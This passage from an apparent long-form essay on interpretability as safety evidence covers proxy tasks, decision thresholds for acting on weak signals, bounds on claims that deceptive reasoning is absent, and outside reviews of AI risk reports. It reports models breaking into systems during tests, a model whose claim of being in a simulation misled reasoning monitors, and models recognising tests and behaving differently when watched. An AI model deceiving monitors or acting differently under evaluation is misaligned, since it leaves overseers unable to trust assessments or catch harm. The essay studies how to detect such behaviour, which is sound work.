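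They also argue that researchers fool themselves easily when nothing outside their own work can prove them wrong. They recommend proxy tasks, which are objective tasks that people can attempt today and that track progress towards the real goal, such as counteracting a model's recognition of tests. Before starting a task, they suggest asking whether success would actually convince you that you had made progress towards the goal. The team's work in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* failed this check, because it improved SAEs by the usual measures but taught the team little about whether SAEs could provide an interpretable account of any activation.

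Lindsey gives partly different reasons for Anthropic's shift, a year later, towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within about 18 months. They include the need to investigate incidents and the concern that reading a model's written reasoning may stop being a good way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

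The cybersecurity incidents support this concern. When Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation led them to the same conclusion. A monitor that reads activations might not be misled in this way. But the tools Anthropic used on the model's activations gave only weak evidence, even to experts who knew what had happened, so they can't yet replace monitors that read reasoning.

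### The case for full reverse engineering

Other researchers still want to explain networks completely. Sharkey and colleagues think understanding mechanisms could give us greater assurance about how AI systems behave. A correct account of a model's mechanisms might predict how it will act in situations nobody thought to test. Cammarata's work at Goodfire gives these researchers another reason for hope, because complete explanations would be more feasible if most neurons really do have one main job.

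Some researchers also doubt that anyone can plan important discoveries. A commenter on the DeepMind post argues that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had only pursued ideas likely to be useful within ten years. Other commenters reply that most progress comes from modest improvements, which could substantially reduce the risks from AI even if nobody solves the whole problem. The histories of scurvy and electricity give each side some support, since lemon juice worked against scurvy without a theory, but people needed one to predict radio waves.

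*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically to measuring progress by proxy tasks. A team that does this has to compare interpretability methods with methods that ignore a network's internals and so avoid the extra effort of studying them. The research that survives is then whatever scored well, which may not be what improved anyone's understanding. The post argues that natural language autoencoders serve neither understanding nor practical use, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description and the tool may make up the thoughts people want to monitor.

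Success on a proxy task can mislead. Suppose a team compares ten methods for finding hidden objectives and picks the one that does best on models like the one Marks and colleagues built. If that method works by detecting traces of the documents used to plant the objective, it could score highest and still find nothing in a model that developed an objective on its own. The more methods the team tests, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a peculiarity of the test. Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% was misleading for the same kind of reason, because a test meant to measure alignment was partly measuring whether the model recognised tests.

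But full reverse engineering also relies on proxies. Researchers need to measure progress toward a complete explanation, and they have used reconstruction error, automated scores for feature descriptions and the share of neurons with one main function. SAEs on random networks showed that such a measure can fail badly. A commenter on the DeepMind post quotes Kuhn's remark that paradigms gain their status by solving a few problems that researchers consider acute. It would be hard to show that an explanation was correct if it never helped with any such problem.

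The two approaches also seem to suit different tasks. A team that wants to block harmful prompts can measure a probe's mistakes directly and replace it if another method does better, so it has little need for a full explanation. Investigators who ask whether Mythos 5 privately doubted its own story have no correct answer to compare with. They have to know what their tools read from an activation and whether the model used it, and they couldn't learn either from a higher score on a detection task.

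## How much evidence should a decision require?

Anthropic described its evidence that Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts as weakly suggestive. Evidence that weak could justify another week of investigation, but hardly the withdrawal of a model that many people use. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill made a similar point about public health in a 1965 address to the Royal Society of Medicine. Researchers mostly cite the address for its nine considerations for judging whether one thing causes another. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* (Phillips and Goodman, 2004) argues that researchers have overlooked its last page and a half, where Hill discusses when to act.

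Hill thought slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because he expected little harm if the suspicion was wrong. Fair evidence might justify replacing a probably carcinogenic oil with a safer one in a limited setting. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they disliked at home, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar they enjoyed. He called these "differential standards before we convict".

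Phillips and Goodman agree with the principle but criticise the first example, in which Hill dismissed the wishes of pregnant women and gave no evidence that losing the drug would do little harm. Bendectin, a popular drug of this kind, later went off the market and eventually regained its reputation. So someone can follow Hill's principle and still decide badly by underestimating the harm of a false alarm.

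Hill also held that the stakes should not influence the analysis of the data. Suppose a safety team labels a feature "deception" on weak evidence because deception would be dangerous, and a manager then sees the label and acts cautiously for the same reason. Together they have counted the danger twice. It is better to estimate the probability of a problem first and consider the consequences afterwards.

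### A threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the problem is real, C1 the cost of a false alarm (acting when there is no problem) and C2 the cost of a miss (failing to act when there is one). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C1, and not acting has an expected cost of pC2. Acting is therefore better when pC2 > (1 − p)C1, which we can rearrange as

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1%.

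The p in this formula, unlike a p-value, has to allow for every way in which the finding could be wrong, including a biased choice of examples. Hill warned that errors of this kind are often larger than the random errors that significance tests measure. A probe that beats 20 random copies of a network has a p-value of about 0.048, but this doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the probe detects deception.

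Suppose a company uses a probe to look for requests that seek help with cyberattacks (all the numbers here are invented). The probe catches 90% of bad requests and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. One request in 10,000 is bad. In a million requests, we would expect:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

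Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are real. A request that sets off an alarm is about 89 times more likely to be bad than one picked at random, but bad requests are so rare that almost every alarm is false.

If a human review costs $20 and missing a bad request costs $10,000, the company should review a request when the probability that it is bad exceeds 20/10,020, or about 0.2%. When the probe raises an alarm, the probability is well above that. Reviewing every alarm would cost about $202,000 and could prevent $900,000 of damage. Without the probe, the company would have to spend $20 million reviewing every request to prevent $1 million of damage.

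If shutting the service down costs $1 million, the threshold is about 99%, and the chance that a single alarm is real is far below that. Closing one customer's account might cost $5,000, which gives a threshold of 33%. An alarm alone doesn't justify that either, but an alarm confirmed by reviewers can. If reviewers confirm 95% of the bad requests and wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless ones, they will confirm about 86 real cases and 100 false ones, so a confirmed alarm has about a 46% chance of being real. This assumes that the reviewers and the probe make unrelated mistakes. The chance will be lower if legitimate questions, such as a security teacher's, mislead both.

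Even an alarm that is probably false could justify a shutdown if missing a real problem would be much worse than shutting down. If the alarm has a 0.9% chance of being correct, the miss would have to be more than about 111 times as bad as the shutdown. A review would usually still be the better first step, unless the damage could happen before it was finished.

Phillips and Goodman point out that leaving things as they are is also a decision. They object equally to regulators who wait for proof of harm and to precautionary rules that restrict something until someone has proved it safe. Both approaches ignore what people already know about how likely the harm is.

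### Claims that nothing is there

One clear case can support the claim that a model reasons deceptively. To support the claim that it doesn't, a researcher has to show that the search covered the right situations and that the tools would have detected deceptive reasoning in them. Otherwise, the search may have found nothing either because the model is honest or because the search was poor.

Statisticians have a simple rule for the best case, in which n independent trials produce no failures. If failures occur at a rate r, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n trials.

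A team that reads 1,000 transcripts and finds no deceptive reasoning can therefore put the rate below about 0.3%. On a service that handles a million requests a day, there could still be almost 3,000 cases daily. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the share of bad requests in the example, the team would have to read 30,000 transcripts and find no deceptive reasoning in any of them.

The rule assumes perfect detection. If a tool catches only a share s of the cases, the bound becomes 3/(sn), so a tool that misses half of them needs twice as many trials to reach the same bound. Researchers seldom know s for deceptive reasoning in real models, and more trials don't help if s is zero.

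The rule also fails when the trials don't represent the conditions that matter. A model that recognises tests may behave differently in use, as Sonnet 4.5 appeared to do. Attackers look for inputs that the testers left out. Running one prompt 1,000 times gives little evidence about other prompts, so the effective number of trials may be much closer to one. If the behaviour needs a trigger that never appears in the tests, a clean result puts no limit on how often it occurs when the trigger is present.

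Even a large scan can miss an incident if it leaves out relevant transcripts, as happened when Anthropic searched for break-ins by Claude models. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it used an automated search to collect the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed another set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found that set in August, while gathering material for outside evaluators, and it contained a fourth incident.

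The wider scan of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is a useful check on detection, but four is a small number. A scan that caught only half of all incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The four may also have been easier to find than average, since earlier searches had found them.

When a claim is about a lasting property of the model, such as a hidden goal, rather than a rate, more trials help only if they add a new chance of detecting it. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and its whole assessment would detect such a goal 80% of the time. If the assessment finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.02/0.92, or about 2%. With a detection rate of 30%, it falls only to 0.07/0.97, or about 7%. In either case, the team could write "we found no evidence of a hidden goal".

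Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting goals, as Marks and colleagues did, but planted goals may be easier to find than natural ones. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, considered this kind of evidence in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It was not surprised that auditors caught behaviours that were so broad, common and easy to trigger, especially with access to the training data. It thought their success was weak evidence that Anthropic would catch much rarer or more sophisticated behaviours.

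### What outside reviewers have concluded

Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue, among other things, that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR has reviewed several of these reports. Its reviews mostly concern behavioural tests, but its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, covers a conclusion that relied partly on interpretability.

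Anthropic claimed that its assessment of Opus 4.6, which included interpretability investigations, had found no evidence of dangerous and consistent goals in the model, and METR agreed. Anthropic also claimed that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. METR found significant problems with the reasoning for this second claim and gave its own view as "uncertain".

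One reason was that Opus 4.6 might recognise the test scenarios as artificial. Another was that METR knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, though none of it was severe. METR also complained that Anthropic had not specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim, so it is hard to say what result would have changed its conclusion.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. The break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January, before METR wrote its review, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. It occurred in a test and not in public use, so it doesn't contradict the review. But it shows how much a record without incidents depends on how carefully people have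 looked for them.

METR didn't judge the interpretability evidence separately, so we can't tell whether its conclusion would have been different without that evidence. Developers could make this clearer by stating what they would have concluded from the behavioural tests alone. In its 2025 review, METR had similarly suggested that Anthropic identify the evidence on which its conclusion depended.

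Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour without anyone knowing. It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and an alignment assessment of them. Several lines of evidence can support a stronger conclusion than any one alone, but only to the extent that they could fail independently. If models behave well in tests because they recognise that they are being tested, this could weaken both the current assessment and the evidence from earlier models. Anthropic lists this as a limitation.

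Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it redacted nothing. A reviewer with only a report can find gaps in the argument, but needs access to the model and the interpretability tool to test whether the tool would detect a planted goal.

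METR doesn't always agree with Anthropic. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, though the section was about AI automating research, not model internals. A larger problem is that reviewers have no agreed standard to apply. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or refute, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control.

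### Three proposed standards

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an interpretability claim should meet three criteria before people use it to evaluate a model. It should be falsifiable, meaning some test could show it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning the method identifies the same mechanism across runs and small changes. And it should be predictive, meaning it specifies what will happen under conditions nobody has tried.

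Their main example is a model that translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose one neuron makes it choose the masculine form, and in the training text every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could then stand for "doctor" or "male", and both explanations would hold whenever someone repeated the analysis on similar text, but they make different predictions about a sentence that describes a female doctor. If the neuron stands for "doctor", the model is guessing gender from the profession, which someone might want to correct, but if it stands for "male", nothing needs correcting.

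Lee and colleagues apply the conditions to four families of methods. One is concept bottleneck models, which are networks that first predict concepts chosen by experts and then use only those concepts to produce an output.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
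| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three conditions. Concept bottleneck models come closest on falsifiability because experts can change a predicted concept and see whether the output improves, as they did with a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. But the concepts seldom carry over to other tasks. One problem with SAEs is that their results depend on the data. For example, researchers used chat conversations to identify a feature connected with refusing requests, but it failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

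These verdicts are too coarse to settle whether a particular finding is dependable. Probes do well on reproducibility, but a probe on a random network can also give much the same result every time. The first Gemini probes failed on long prompts, regardless of how probes perform in general. An engineer has to apply the conditions to the specific probe and use.

Lee and colleagues also call falsifiability and reproducibility minimal criteria for action. Hill's reasoning suggests that this is too strict for low-stakes actions. A feature that appears in only one of two SAEs could still be a good reason to read 20 transcripts, because reading them takes little time and might reveal a serious problem. The same evidence would be far too weak to justify editing a model with millions of users.

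*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a procedure for reporting findings rather than conditions that findings must meet. Researchers should state which questions, candidate explanations and error measure they chose, report the remaining error and its uncertainty, and compare the result with null models. A researcher could then report that the indirect-object circuit scored 87% with a given type of ablation, but could not call it "the circuit" for the task.

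The procedure has no pass mark, so it is easy to combine with a threshold based on how bad a mistake would be. Two people could read the same report and reasonably act differently because a mistake would be worse for one than for the other. The procedure's weakness is that a researcher can report everything properly about questions that don't matter for the decision.

As it stands, the claim "no deceptive reasoning was found" would not meet the requirements of either proposal. Under Lee and colleagues' conditions, someone would have to state beforehand what result would refute the claim. The reporting procedure would require the researchers to describe the inputs they searched and how often their tools miss a real case. The most useful comparison here is a system known to reason deceptively, the opposite of a null model, since the tools should detect its deception.

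The strictest proposal is the compact proof, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi also favour. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove a minimum accuracy at picking the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, the exact accuracy can also be proved by running the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. This requires no understanding of how the model works, but it is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of only ten tokens.

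An explanation can make the proof much shorter. In an invented example, a researcher works out that an attention head finds the largest of four numbers and copies it to the output. This gives the right answer a lead of 10 points, and each of the other three numbers can reduce the lead by at most 2. The lead is at least 4 for every input with that largest number, so the network always gets those inputs right. If the largest number is 63, the researcher needs to check the effect of only 64 values, one at a time, instead of all 262,144 combinations of three.

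Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that matched the networks more closely gave better guarantees.

The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks is noise that the explanation doesn't account for. In the example above, suppose the researcher can show only that each of the three smaller numbers reduces the lead by at most 4. The guaranteed lead is then 10 − 12 = −2, and the proof fails, even if the three worst cases never occur together and the network is always right. A larger network has many more parts and layers, so the worst-case allowances add up. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues got useful guarantees for some networks that combine permutations, but those networks were also tiny.

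Requiring a proof would rule out nearly everything that researchers have reported about language models, including the indirect-object circuit. A proof covers inputs that nobody has tested, which sampling can't do, but it needs an exact definition of success. We have one for "the largest number" but not for "an honest answer". The definition also has to suit the decision. If one request in 10,000 is bad, a probe that never raises an alarm is right 99.99% of the time, so a proof of 99.99% accuracy would be useless to a company relying on the probe.

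### Retesting after a model changes

Whether to retest a finding also depends on the harm L that relying on a broken finding would cause and the effort T that the test would take, measured on the same scale. If there is a probability q that a change to the model has broken the finding, the test is worth running when q × L is greater than T, assuming it would reveal the failure. A probe takes little effort to test, so a company should probably retest it after every round of training, while a full circuit analysis may be worth repeating only after larger changes.

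Suppose the company in the example updates its model and keeps the old probe. On the new model, the probe catches 60% of bad requests and raises false alarms on 3% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would now raise 60 real alarms and 29,997 false ones, so only about 0.2% of alarms would be real. That is almost exactly the threshold for a $20 review, so the reviews would barely pay for themselves. The only sign of this in the probe's output might be that there were three times as many alarms.

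The retest has to be large enough to detect such a change. With 100 harmless prompts, we would expect one false alarm at the old rate and three at the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 prompts, we would expect about 100 and 300, which is too large a difference to be due to chance.

A model's name is a poor guide to how much the model has changed. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and abilities to make dangerous goals very unlikely. After seeing private information about the changes, METR thought they might be too large for the earlier model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the later one. Even a model's release version can count as a changed model if researchers read activations from an early snapshot, as they did with Claude Fable 5.1.

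Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 lists the claims that must remain true for its assessment to apply to later models, and interpretability researchers could do the same for their findings. METR wanted to add the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because such a developer might have weaker safeguards. The list for a probe might specify the model's weights and the longest prompt the probe has been tested on, and state that nobody has used its readings in training. When one of these conditions no longer holds, the engineers know that they have to test the probe again.

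Some of these conditions can fail while the model stays the same. Users may start sending longer prompts or writing in another language, and attackers may learn what triggers an alarm. Repeated use of a test can also weaken it, as Goodhart's law predicts, so METR recommends that Anthropic set aside some assessment techniques and never use them to improve a model. A team could do the same with a probe, using it only for a final check.

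Claims that a behaviour is absent take the most work to re-establish after a model is trained further. An engineer can check that a direction still tracks cyberattacks by running a set of labelled prompts. But a team that wants to claim again that deceptive reasoning occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 cases needs another 30,000 clean trials on the new model, and must also recheck that its tools can detect such reasoning there. The old trials don't count towards the total, because the further training may have introduced the behaviour.
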